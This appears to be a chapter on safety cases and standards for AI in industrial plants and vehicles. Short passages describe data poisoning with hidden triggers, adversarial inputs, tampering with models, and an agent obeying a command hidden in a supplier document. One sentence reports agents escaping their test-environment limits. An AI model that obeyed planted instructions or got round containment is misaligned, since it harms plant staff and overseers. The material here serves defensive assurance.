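*HatMan*, an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns of physical consequences if someone can disable or modify a plant's ability to fail safely. The attack it describes showed that a safety system may not stay separate from ordinary control when someone is trying to defeat that separation, and that the last safeguard may itself be the target. Reliability tests would not have revealed the weakness, because they measure how often equipment fails by accident. Finding it would have required checking whether an intruder could reach the safety controllers.

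To see what such an attack does to a safety calculation, suppose an intruder in the unattended reactor controls both the process controller and the shutdown. The intruder can raise the pressure and also block the response, so the shutdown's probability of failure on demand becomes 1, whatever its safety integrity level. Only the mechanical relief valve remains, and it fails 1 time in 100. To keep ruptures below the tolerable rate, such intrusions would have to happen less than

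0.000002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year,

or once in 5,000 years. No plant has records that could support this figure. Past frequencies are also a poor guide, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods.

### How learned components add exposure

An attacker can exploit a conventional controller through its network, passwords or programming tools. A learned component usually has all of these weaknesses and some of its own.

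An attacker can manipulate the inputs to an AI-enabled controller. A trained model may respond badly to an unusual combination of readings, even if each reading looks plausible by itself. Random testing is unlikely to find that combination, but an attacker can search for it. The 3/n rule gives little assurance against such an attack because it is valid only when the tests resemble conditions in service.

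An attacker could also plant misleading examples in the reactor records used to train the model. The model may then behave normally except when a particular signal appears, and it could pass all 1,500 shutdown tests if none contained that signal.

An intruder may also alter the finished model. An engineer can read the rule "close the valve above this pressure" and notice a wrong number, but a changed parameter among millions has no obvious meaning. The plant can still detect that the file differs from the approved copy, though this check doesn't help if the approved copy was already bad.

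Agents built on language models have a further weakness because they receive both instructions and information as text. If someone hides a command in a supplier's document, an agent that reads the document to plan maintenance may follow the command as if it came from the plant's staff. The harm depends on what the agent has permission to do.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and showed it to a neural network trained to recognise road signs. The network gave the wrong answer they intended in 100 percent of images taken in the laboratory and 84.8 percent of video frames taken from a moving car.

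Looking at the sign repeatedly would not have helped much. Even if errors in successive frames were independent, the network would be wrong in six frames in a row about 37 percent of the time (0.848⁶). But the study tested a sign classifier, and a complete car might also use a map or notice that other vehicles are stopping. The percentages measure how well a chosen attack worked on that classifier and don't show how often anyone will attempt one on the road.

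A guard with its own sensor can limit the damage from any of these attacks, as long as the attacker can't reach the guard too.

AI agents can also get past barriers without an outside attacker. Developers have documented agents getting around the limits of their test environments. These were failures to contain software during testing, not failures of industrial control, but they are a reason to test whether an agent can get around a plant's barriers before treating those barriers as independent of it.

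### What one case can settle

A single well-documented failure can refute a general claim. The Lion Air crash was enough to show that pilots don't always respond to an MCAS malfunction within three seconds. Investigation reports can also reveal a mechanism that other companies hadn't considered. An engineer at a rival company could read that the software in the Tempe crash discarded tracking history, and check within days whether their own software does the same.

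Investigators sometimes find that the automation was not at fault. In 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that NTSB data showed he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Without that data, the crash might well have entered the statistics as a software failure.

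But even a large collection of accident reports can't give a failure rate, because investigators select cases that went wrong. The reactor's operator, for example, catches nine in ten of the controller's errors. If the controller makes 100 errors and each one the operator misses leads to an accident, investigators will study ten accidents, and the operator will have failed in all of them. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that operators are useless, although this one prevented 90 accidents.

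The same selection affects the real cases. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault and landed safely. In 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. Those crashes, like the one in Tempe, show that a supervisor can fail, but estimating how often requires experiments or a record that includes the errors supervisors caught.

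A failure rate also has to count failures and opportunities over the same set of encounters. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States. The article reports at least two dozen violations in Austin. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the violations are from one city and the encounters are nationwide. NHTSA has since counted more incidents, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't check the officer's other claim, that Waymo's cars handle school buses better than people do.

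### Which failures come to light

The number of known failures depends on how they are recorded. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. In a city whose buses had no cameras, Waymo's cars could break the law just as often and leave far fewer records. NHTSA opened its first inquiry into the problem because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Some public databases depend directly on the press. OECD's *Amazon Zoox Recalls Robotaxis After AI System Crash in Las Vegas* (2025) is an entry in an international incident monitor that classifies events from news articles, so a failure that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from the monitor.

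In its investigation of the Ford crashes, NTSB (2026) found that no federal rule requires cars with partial automation to record crash data, and that manufacturers don't know enough about crashes involving these cars. A company that installs good recorders may therefore appear to have more failures than a competitor that installs none. NTSB wants data recording and automatic crash notification to be mandatory.

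Companies also have reasons to leave information out of their reports. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise had to report to NHTSA. It gave the agency a video the next day, but NHTSA found that two of Cruise's reports failed to disclose that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company later recalled all 950 of its cars. Chapman (2024), writing for the Associated Press, reports that Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced a further $500,000 payment under an agreement to defer a criminal charge (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Crash statistics compiled from Cruise's original reports would have counted the collision correctly but given no sign that the car's own response to it was dangerous.

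## How the evidence is joined in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, built from several kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a reactor, test records are used to estimate an upper bound on how often the shutdown fails, a proof shows that the controller stays within set limits as long as the plant matches its model, and accident reports show which assumptions to check.

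In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases are part of goal-setting regulation, under which a company has to explain why its own plant is safe enough and the regulator judges the explanation. A prescriptive rule, by contrast, might require a relief valve of a certain size, and a company complies by fitting one. Goal-setting regulation suits new technology, for which nobody has written detailed rules, but the company writes the argument used to decide whether it may operate.

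### What a safety case contains

Here is a small piece of one, for the logic of the reactor's shutdown:

- Claim: the logic fails less than 2 times in 1,000 demands.
- Context: one version of the program, on one recipe.
- Evidence: 1,500 simulated demands without a failure.
- Argument: the simulated demands represent real ones, so by the 3/n rule the tests support the claim with 95 percent confidence.
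- Known doubt: the tests never moved the valve.

Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram, in which each claim branches into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly.

The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for an AI system because it puts evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without an argument linking the two, a reviewer can't tell whether the evidence is relevant. In the shutdown example, the reviewer wouldn't know to ask whether all 1,500 tests repeated the same pressure ramp.

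### A case for the reactor

The top claim for the unattended reactor is that, on its stated recipe, the vessel ruptures less than 0.000002 times a year. The argument multiplies the demand rate by the failure probabilities of the shutdown and the relief valve:

0.1 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.000002.

Inspection records can support the relief valve's figure. The rest of the calculation depends on five sub-claims.

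| Sub-claim | Evidence that could support it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers every credible way to burst the vessel | Hazard studies, past incidents, simulator searches | A reaction nobody thought of |
| The controller causes less than 0.1 demands a year (most likely to fail) | Thirty failure-free reactor-years, plant trials, a proof about normal operation | Too little running time on the current version |
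| The shutdown meets SIL 2 and fails independently of the controller and relief valve | Logic and valve tests, a review of shared sensors, power and maintenance | One deposit that blocks a sensor and a valve |
| Nobody changes the software, recipe or equipment without rechecking the other claims | Version records, comparisons of old and new software | A supplier's unannounced update |
| An intruder can't defeat both the controller and the shutdown | Network inspections, attempted break-ins by hired testers | Attackers who change their methods |

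The claim about the demand rate is the weakest because its evidence takes the longest to collect and may not apply after retraining. The claim about attacks is harder to quantify, but engineers can strengthen it with physical measures, such as a shutdown with no network connection.

The three figures also use up the whole tolerable rate, leaving none of it for attacks or for hazards that don't involve the controller. If the company can show that the shutdown fails less than 1 time in 1,000, half the rate is left for those other risks.

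A company that can't support one sub-claim can sometimes weaken it and strengthen another. This happened at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The station's software-based protection system was supposed to fail no more than 1 time in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could carry a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure after examining how the software was written and analysing its code. Statistical tests supported the figure only after the plant had its licence.

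The reactor company could do the same by claiming one demand a year and either fitting a SIL 3 shutdown or keeping the operator.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The second sub-claim needs its own argument because the controller's behaviour comes from data and training. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method, developed at the University of York, for building one. Each of its six stages ends with a template for part of the argument, which developers fill in.

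1. Scoping. Engineers work out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. This stage gives the argument its top claim, such as the limit of 0.1 demands a year.
2. Safety requirements. Developers translate that claim into properties they can measure in a model. For the reactor, one might be that the controller commands full cooling within five seconds of a pump failure. Experts or simulations then check that a model with these properties would satisfy the original claim.
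3. Data. Developers specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divide them into separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The argument receives the data sets, a log of how the developers made them and the results of checks on them.
4. Training. Developers compare candidate models and choose one. They hand over the model, its internal test results and a log that justifies their choices.
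5. Verification. People who are independent of the developers test the model on data it has never encountered, or prove properties of it. Every safety requirement needs at least one such check.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the real system and test it in realistic scenarios. They contribute the test results, a log of the errors to expect from the model, and evidence that the system stays safe when those errors occur.

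The data stage can reveal gaps in even a large data set. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a systematic check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They also want the verification team to look for realistic ways to break the model, and to keep its data secret so that developers can't fix the model for those examples alone. For the reactor, this team's tests should include the cooling failure during a change of feed, which the operating records might lack.

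AMLAS assumes that the requirement from the first stage is correct. If it is wrong, even a flawless AMLAS argument will show only that the controller meets the wrong requirement. The system's wider safety case therefore has to show that the requirement is right. McDermid and colleagues describe a companion process called SACE, whose eight phases cover the whole autonomous system. One phase traces possible failures, such as a missed detection, up to their effects on the system.

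AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues think it can help with controllers trained by trial and error, especially with their requirements and data, but these controllers would need further methods.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for an automatic emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. When the simulated radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that differ too much from the training data, to keep the car from braking hard for a harmless object. The operating domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

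Engineers who had no part in developing the model tested it on 208,884 new images. These showed simple shapes and three people not in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
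| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in five successive images within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model met every requirement, but only with the cage. The cage cut false detections by a factor of 14 but also rejected real pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose almost eighteenfold.

A breakdown of the results also raises doubt about whether the system recognises people whatever they look like, as the case requires. The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. He appears in about a third of the nearby images, so the system missed him in roughly 8 percent of the nearby images that show him. That is above the 7 percent limit but doesn't breach it, because the limit applies to pedestrians overall. Borg and colleagues checked children separately as the most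 troublesome group, although children accounted for only about 200 of the added misses.

In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, the car started braking every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had barely slowed from 16 metres a second. Probably no brake could have prevented that crash. Both drives that ended in collisions counted as passes because the requirement was to begin braking, so the verdicts alone don't show that the car hit anyone.

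The test images came from fewer than 1,900 simulated scenarios, which contained only what someone had programmed. The case also excludes deliberate attacks and includes no systematic analysis of how it would carry over to a real car. The project found that industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so it removed most traces of who had contributed what. A company that deploys a real braking system can't avoid responsibility this way.

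### Proposals for newer kinds of AI

SMIRK has one narrow task, but Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many abilities of a modern AI system only after training it, whereas traditional safety cases assume a system built to a specification. They propose reusable templates for recurring problems, such as judging a system when there is no agreed set of right answers. Developers may then have to argue by comparison, for example that the AI is no worse than the people it replaces. This is a weaker claim than the one made for the reactor, because often nobody has formally established how safe the existing arrangement is.

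Lee and colleagues also want the safety case to be updated with each version of the system, validated by an outside body and stored in a registry. They warn that an outside supplier may update a model without the system owner's control. If the reactor's controller used such a model, the fourth sub-claim in its safety case would fail even if the plant's own staff followed every procedure.

Systems that accept instructions in ordinary language need further claims. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a case for SimLingo, an AI driver that follows instructions in a simulator. For each of nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking and reversing, they considered what a dangerous instruction could do. They argued in separate branches that the system rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones. The same structure would suit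 a plant controller that takes typed requests. Such a controller should refuse to increase the feed when cooling is weak, but obey an order to stop.

Feakins and colleagues object that many proposed safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models begin after development and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. The comparison is useful for decisions such as which data to train on. But an engine's designers can usually predict how it will behave, while the developers of a large AI model often can't, so their safety cases will probably depend more on tests.

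### How doubts combine

Suppose the reactor company is 95 percent confident in each of its five sub-claims. Multiplying gives 0.95⁵, or 77 percent confidence in all of them together, but this assumes that the doubts are independent. If 4 of the 5 percentage points of doubt in each claim come from one shared assumption, that the engineers understand the reaction, the chance that all five claims are true is

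0.96 × (0.95 ÷ 0.96)⁵ = 0.91.

When two arguments support the same claim, multiplying their probabilities of being wrong can make the safety case look stronger than it is. Suppose simulator tests and a mathematical proof each give 95 percent confidence in the controller. If they were independent, the probability that both are wrong would be 0.05², or 0.0025. But if both use the same model of the reaction being controlled, and that model has a 4 percent chance of being wrong, the probability is about 0.04, or 16 times higher.

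When nobody knows how much the claims depend on each other, the cautious method is to add up the doubts about each claim, as in the earlier example of software updates. Here that gives at least 75 percent confidence that all the claims are true.

Another common shortcut is to replace a strong claim that is almost certain with a weaker one, and then treat the weaker one as fact. An assessor might say, "I'm 99 percent sure that this system fails less than 1 time in 100,000, so I can safely use 1 in 1,000." Bishop and colleagues tested this reasoning. If x is the doubt and y is the claimed limit, the probability of failure at the next demand could be as high as

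x + y − xy,

because in the worst case a system that breaks the limit fails every time. With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, the result is about 0.01, which is ten times the assessor's supposedly safe figure. To use 0.002 for the reactor's shutdown, an engineer who claims a limit of 0.001 would have to be 99.9 percent sure of it. Testing makes this less severe, since a shutdown that always fails would fail its first test.

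In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, people writing a safety case search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument might be wrong. They then refute each defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument, or record the defeater as a remaining doubt and judge whether they can accept it. One defeater for SMIRK is that the safety cage rejects construction workers. The developers could retrain the cage with pictures of workers, exclude roadworks from the operating domain, or show with many more test drives that the car still brakes in time. The case should also keep refuted defeaters so that a later reviewer can check whether the refutations still hold.

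### Cases written to persuade

A company writes a safety case to get permission to operate, so it has a reason to collect favourable evidence and stop looking. Feakins and colleagues describe the result as "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 concluded that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave proposed using "risk cases" instead, but the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

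Independent review is the usual remedy. Bishop and colleagues quote British nuclear principles that require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software, its design and production process, and the test programme. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and the 2009 review criticised the adviser for endorsing work it hadn't properly examined. Reviewers should therefore have to record which defeaters they looked for and how, so that others can judge whether the review was serious.

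Nancy Leveson, who helped run the multi-version software experiment discussed earlier, argued in 2011 that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there is little evidence that safety cases work. Such evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare, and industries that introduce safety cases often change their training and inspections at the same time. SMIRK shows that a team can complete a safety case, but it doesn't show that writing one made the brake safer.

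The lack of evidence matters for AI because developers often justify safety cases by pointing out that other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues add that this justification fails if developers adopt the name without the methods. They also respond to Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, by arguing that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. To help settle the question, researchers could plant known faults in several designs, give some reviewers a safety case and others the same evidence without the argument, and count how many faults each group finds.

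### When to reopen the case

A safety case can also be correct when it is approved but become outdated as the plant changes. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the assumptions behind a learned component throughout its use. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight would measure the light and return control to the driver at dusk.

The reactor company can choose indicators for each sub-claim and decide in advance what would reopen the case:

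- The shutdown has to act. At 0.1 demands a year, there is about a 10 percent chance of at least one in any year, so a single demand calls for an investigation. Two in a year would happen only about 1 time in 200, and the company should then withdraw the claim.
- The sensors report conditions outside the range of the training data.
- The shutdown valve fails a routine test.
- The controller's software, the catalyst or the supplier of the feed changes.
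- Someone connects to the shutdown's programming port without authorisation.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls such measures safety performance indicators. Most of those listed can reveal a problem to the company before anyone gets hurt. An injury rate alone would be a poor indicator, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed.

The company should also decide before start-up how it will respond if the demand-rate claim fails. It could bring back the operator, which raises the limit to one demand a year. If two demands in a year cast doubt on this limit too, the company should return to the old controller. Deciding later is risky because the managers who would have to reopen the case may lose money by doing so.

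## What standards and regulators accept as proof

The reactor company's safety case has to convince an independent assessor, who will usually judge it against a published standard. The basic standard for electronic and software-based protection is IEC 61508. Standards for particular industries are derived from it, including IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery. IEC publishes these standards but leaves certification to independent bodies, according to the foreword to its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). IEC 61508 has no legal force of its own, but a regulator may treat it as good practice. In Europe, manufacturers can also use recognised standards to help show that a machine meets the law, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes.

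### AI in the 2010 edition

In the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, Table A.2 of the software part rates software design techniques. It lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as NR, or "not recommended", at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer can still use the technique at the higher levels if they explain why during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

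Engineers disagree about how much this entry covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets it as advising against AI in general at SIL 2 and above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) reports an interpretation that discourages AI even for diagnostics.

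In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) read the entry more narrowly. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They point out that IEC's explanation describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults in the control system, which could make the system unpredictable. They argue that the entry doesn't apply to AI that performs the control function itself, because that AI isn't reacting to a fault.

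The narrow reading fits the text better. IEC's explanation mentions rules that engineers derive from a specification and check against it, which sounds more like an expert system than a network trained on data. But this reading doesn't help the reactor company much, because the rest of the standard still requires software that engineers can trace to a specification and test against it, which is hard to do with a learned runaway detector.

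### Three technology classes and an unfinished third edition

The third edition deals with AI through three technology classes, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 defines:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology using existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that make up the difference.
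- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of methods that would make up the difference.

The class depends on how well people can analyse the model. For the reactor, a simple formula would be class I if an engineer had checked its few numbers. The two-unit network from the discussion of proof might also be class I, because an engineer can work out its entire output range by hand. A larger network that verification tools can still check might be class II, and one with millions of parameters that nobody can analyse would be class III. A single product can have parts in different classes. In an ISO/IEC example, a neural network runs on ordinary C++ libraries, and the libraries are class I while the network is class II or III.

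The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and covers class II only in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned technical specification. For class III, it includes only a note that developers can apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs the software. A supplier could therefore truthfully sell a computer for running neural networks as SIL 3, even though a network running on it would have no SIL.

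Neither the general part nor the software part of the third edition of IEC 61508 was available in final form in December 2026. IEC (2026) lists the general part as still in development, with voting closed on 13 November. The listing for the software part (IEC, 2026) gives the same date and mentions separate guidance on data-driven systems and new requirements for regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after a change. Those requirements would matter to a company that retrains its controller. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

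TS 22440 seems further behind. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Comments on a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described the specification as under development. If IEC publishes first, its rule for class II will refer developers to a document that isn't yet final.

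### Six usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also classifies AI by its role. The examples here apply its six levels to the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A runaway detector that closes the feed valve |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system without making such decisions | A model that diagnoses faulty pressure sensors |
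| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the shutdown program |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A tool that designs a sensor-fault display |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the shutdown must act |
| D | Sits outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A model that predicts product quality |

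Existing standards are enough for class I at every level, but for classes II and III only at level D. At levels A1 to C, class II systems must meet additional requirements, and ISO/IEC know of no suitable set of methods for class III. Training must also finish before deployment at those levels, while at level D the AI may continue to learn in service.

If the reactor's runaway detector is a large neural network, it falls at level A1 in class III, so the company has no accepted way to develop it. A simpler detector based on the known physics of the reaction might do the same job and fall in class I.

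The reactor's learned controller is at level C, since ISO/IEC's example of that level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. If the controller is a large network, the grid contains no accepted method for it either, even if the reactor has a conventional shutdown system.

A third system, an AI tool that Flehmig and colleagues designed for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen, is harder to classify. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed space, the tool estimates the leak rate from sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators can then act before the concentration reaches 4 percent, the level at which hydrogen becomes flammable and a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves. Flehmig and colleagues put the tool at level D because the shutdown works independently of it.

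Level C seems a better fit. The tool is meant to lower the demand rate by letting operators prevent emergency shutdowns, but a wrong forecast could raise that rate if it led operators to wait. In tests, the average error in predicted concentration was about 0.018. If that is a fraction of the air by volume, it is nearly half the flammability limit. The data came from a laboratory channel because no open data set existed for the space inside a ship.

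The designers can reply that the shutdown still works even if the forecast is bad. That would justify level D if the company's risk calculation assumes no risk reduction from the tool and includes any extra demands it might place on the shutdown. But the choice matters a lot because level D lets the company use a class III model and let it keep learning, neither of which is allowed at level C.

### What other industries require

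Carmakers have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast, so it asks developers to write a safety argument for each project. UL 4600, the safety-case standard for autonomous products, takes a similar approach. Braband and Schäbe quote a warning from its 2019 draft: "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle."

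In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper and later proposals cover AI that assists people or works with them, but not fully autonomous AI. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for how developers build learned components for aircraft. In nuclear power, the US, UK and Canadian regulators published joint principles in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. A report by IEC (2023) proposes a structure for future nuclear AI standards, so work on those standards is still at an early stage. For machinery, the EU has a binding law, Regulation 2023/1230.

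| Rules | Legal force | Evidence required | Learning after approval | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | A project-specific argument backed by data checks, tests and safety analysis | Possible through retraining, revalidation and re-approval | The manufacturer, plus any outside assessor or authority |
| Road vehicles: UL 4600 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | A full safety case and indicators from service | Possible if the safety case covers it | The manufacturer and an independent assessor |
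| Aviation: EASA's AI proposals | Proposals and guidance under binding approval law | A defined operating domain, checks on data and training, and explanations for users | No, developers freeze the model | EASA |
| Aviation: ARP6983/ED-324 | Voluntary, as a possible way to meet approval rules | Records that link requirements, data and the trained model | No, it concerns models trained beforehand | The aviation authority |
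| Nuclear: joint US, UK and Canadian principles | Advisory, although plant licences are binding | An argument suited to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of failure | No general permission, and safety-related changes need review | The plant operator and national regulator |
| Machinery: EU Regulation 2023/1230 | Binding from 20 January 2027 | A risk assessment that includes the AI's intended later behaviour, plus tests and technical records | Possible within the limits that the manufacturer assessed | An independent body for self-evolving safety components |

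None of these AI rules sets a general failure rate for the learned model, the way a SIL does for a safety function. Most of the evidence they require is about how developers chose their data, trained the model and tested it. Good methods make a dangerous model less likely, but for the reactor calculation an assessor still needs to know how often the shutdown fails, and can't work that out from training logs.

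The documents also differ on what learning in service means. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a cycle in which developers collect data from vehicles, retrain the model and approve it again before redeployment, so vehicles run a fixed version between updates. The machinery regulation also covers safety components whose behaviour evolves by itself. It requires the manufacturer to anticipate that evolution in its risk assessment and keep the machine within its defined task and space. A fence and a speed limit can enforce part of this for a robot arm, but no equivalent barrier limits a reactor's possible chemical states.

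### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries, and its definition of a safety component, as adopted in 2024, is broader than IEC's definition of a safety function. It covers parts that perform a safety function and parts whose failure endangers people or property. The reactor's learned controller could therefore be a safety component even though the shutdown provides the protection.

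The Act imposes its high-risk duties on AI in products such as machines, lifts and pressure equipment if two conditions hold. The AI must be a safety component, or itself a product under one of the listed laws, and the relevant law must require an outside body to assess the product. The learned runaway detector would probably meet both conditions if a supplier sold it as a safety accessory for pressure equipment. The duties include risk management, data checks, automatic record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity can also be high-risk under a separate list of uses.

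An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the separate list, which includes energy and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The machinery regulation applies from January 2027, about a year and a half before the later of those dates. Klüver and colleagues note that it treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component. If such a component uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer needs an independent assessment. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets the manufacturer show compliance with both laws in a single assessment. The Omnibus was also meant to simplify how the Act works alongside other laws, so manufacturers should check the amended text before relying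 on this.

A model that stops learning before sale may not count as self-evolving, in which case the machinery rules may not require an outside assessment. Without that requirement, the model would not meet one of the two conditions for high-risk status under the AI Act. A manufacturer could therefore avoid both sets of checks by freezing the model. A frozen model is easier to test, but it can still miss a person standing next to a press.

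The AI Act leaves most of its requirements for cars and aircraft to future rules under vehicle and aviation law, so a carmaker doesn't go through the Act's ordinary assessment.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which set few requirements for how well automated driving software must perform. NHTSA can investigate a defect and require a recall, and some states, such as California, also require permits. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. For fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426 requires the authority to examine the manufacturer's safety management and documents and to test the vehicle. The manufacturer must then report on safety in service.

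Waymo's school-bus fault shows the weakness of acting only after deployment, since the recall came only after cars had begun passing stopped school buses. A European authority might have asked about the new prediction software before it was deployed, but would have found the fault only if someone had thought to test the software with a stopped school bus.

How much an approval test helps depends on how often a fault causes harm. Suppose an authority tests a car for 100,000 miles, and the fleet will drive 5 million miles a week.

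- If the fault causes harm once in 10,000 miles, the test is almost certain to reveal it. Without the test, the fleet would cause about 500 cases of harm in its first week.
- If the fault causes harm once in 10 million miles, the test has only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. The fleet would cause harm about once every two weeks, so monitoring in service is much more likely to detect the fault.

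An authority can also find rare faults by examining the safety case, but only if it challenges the case's assumptions. The 737 MAX passed certification even though its design relied on official guidance that overestimated how quickly pilots respond. Approval therefore serves a different purpose from recall, and European authorities can use both. The American system leaves approval largely to the company, which is harder to justify for a chemical plant, where the first serious failure may kill many people.

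### Do standards keep useful AI out?

ISO/IEC acknowledge that some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists rail, process, machinery, nuclear and aviation standards as similarly strict. It found only the car standard, ISO 26262, without such a restriction, because that standard didn't mention AI. The aviation case is less clear. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, doesn't single out neural networks for a ban, but it requires code to be traced back to requirements, which is hard to do for neural networks.

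Unclear wording may also discourage uses that the standards never prohibited. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway software standard that would acknowledge AI's potential in work that isn't safety-critical. It would also explain that the table of techniques is mainly for designing safety-related functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools. The plan to add this explanation suggests that some readers interpret the current standard more strictly.

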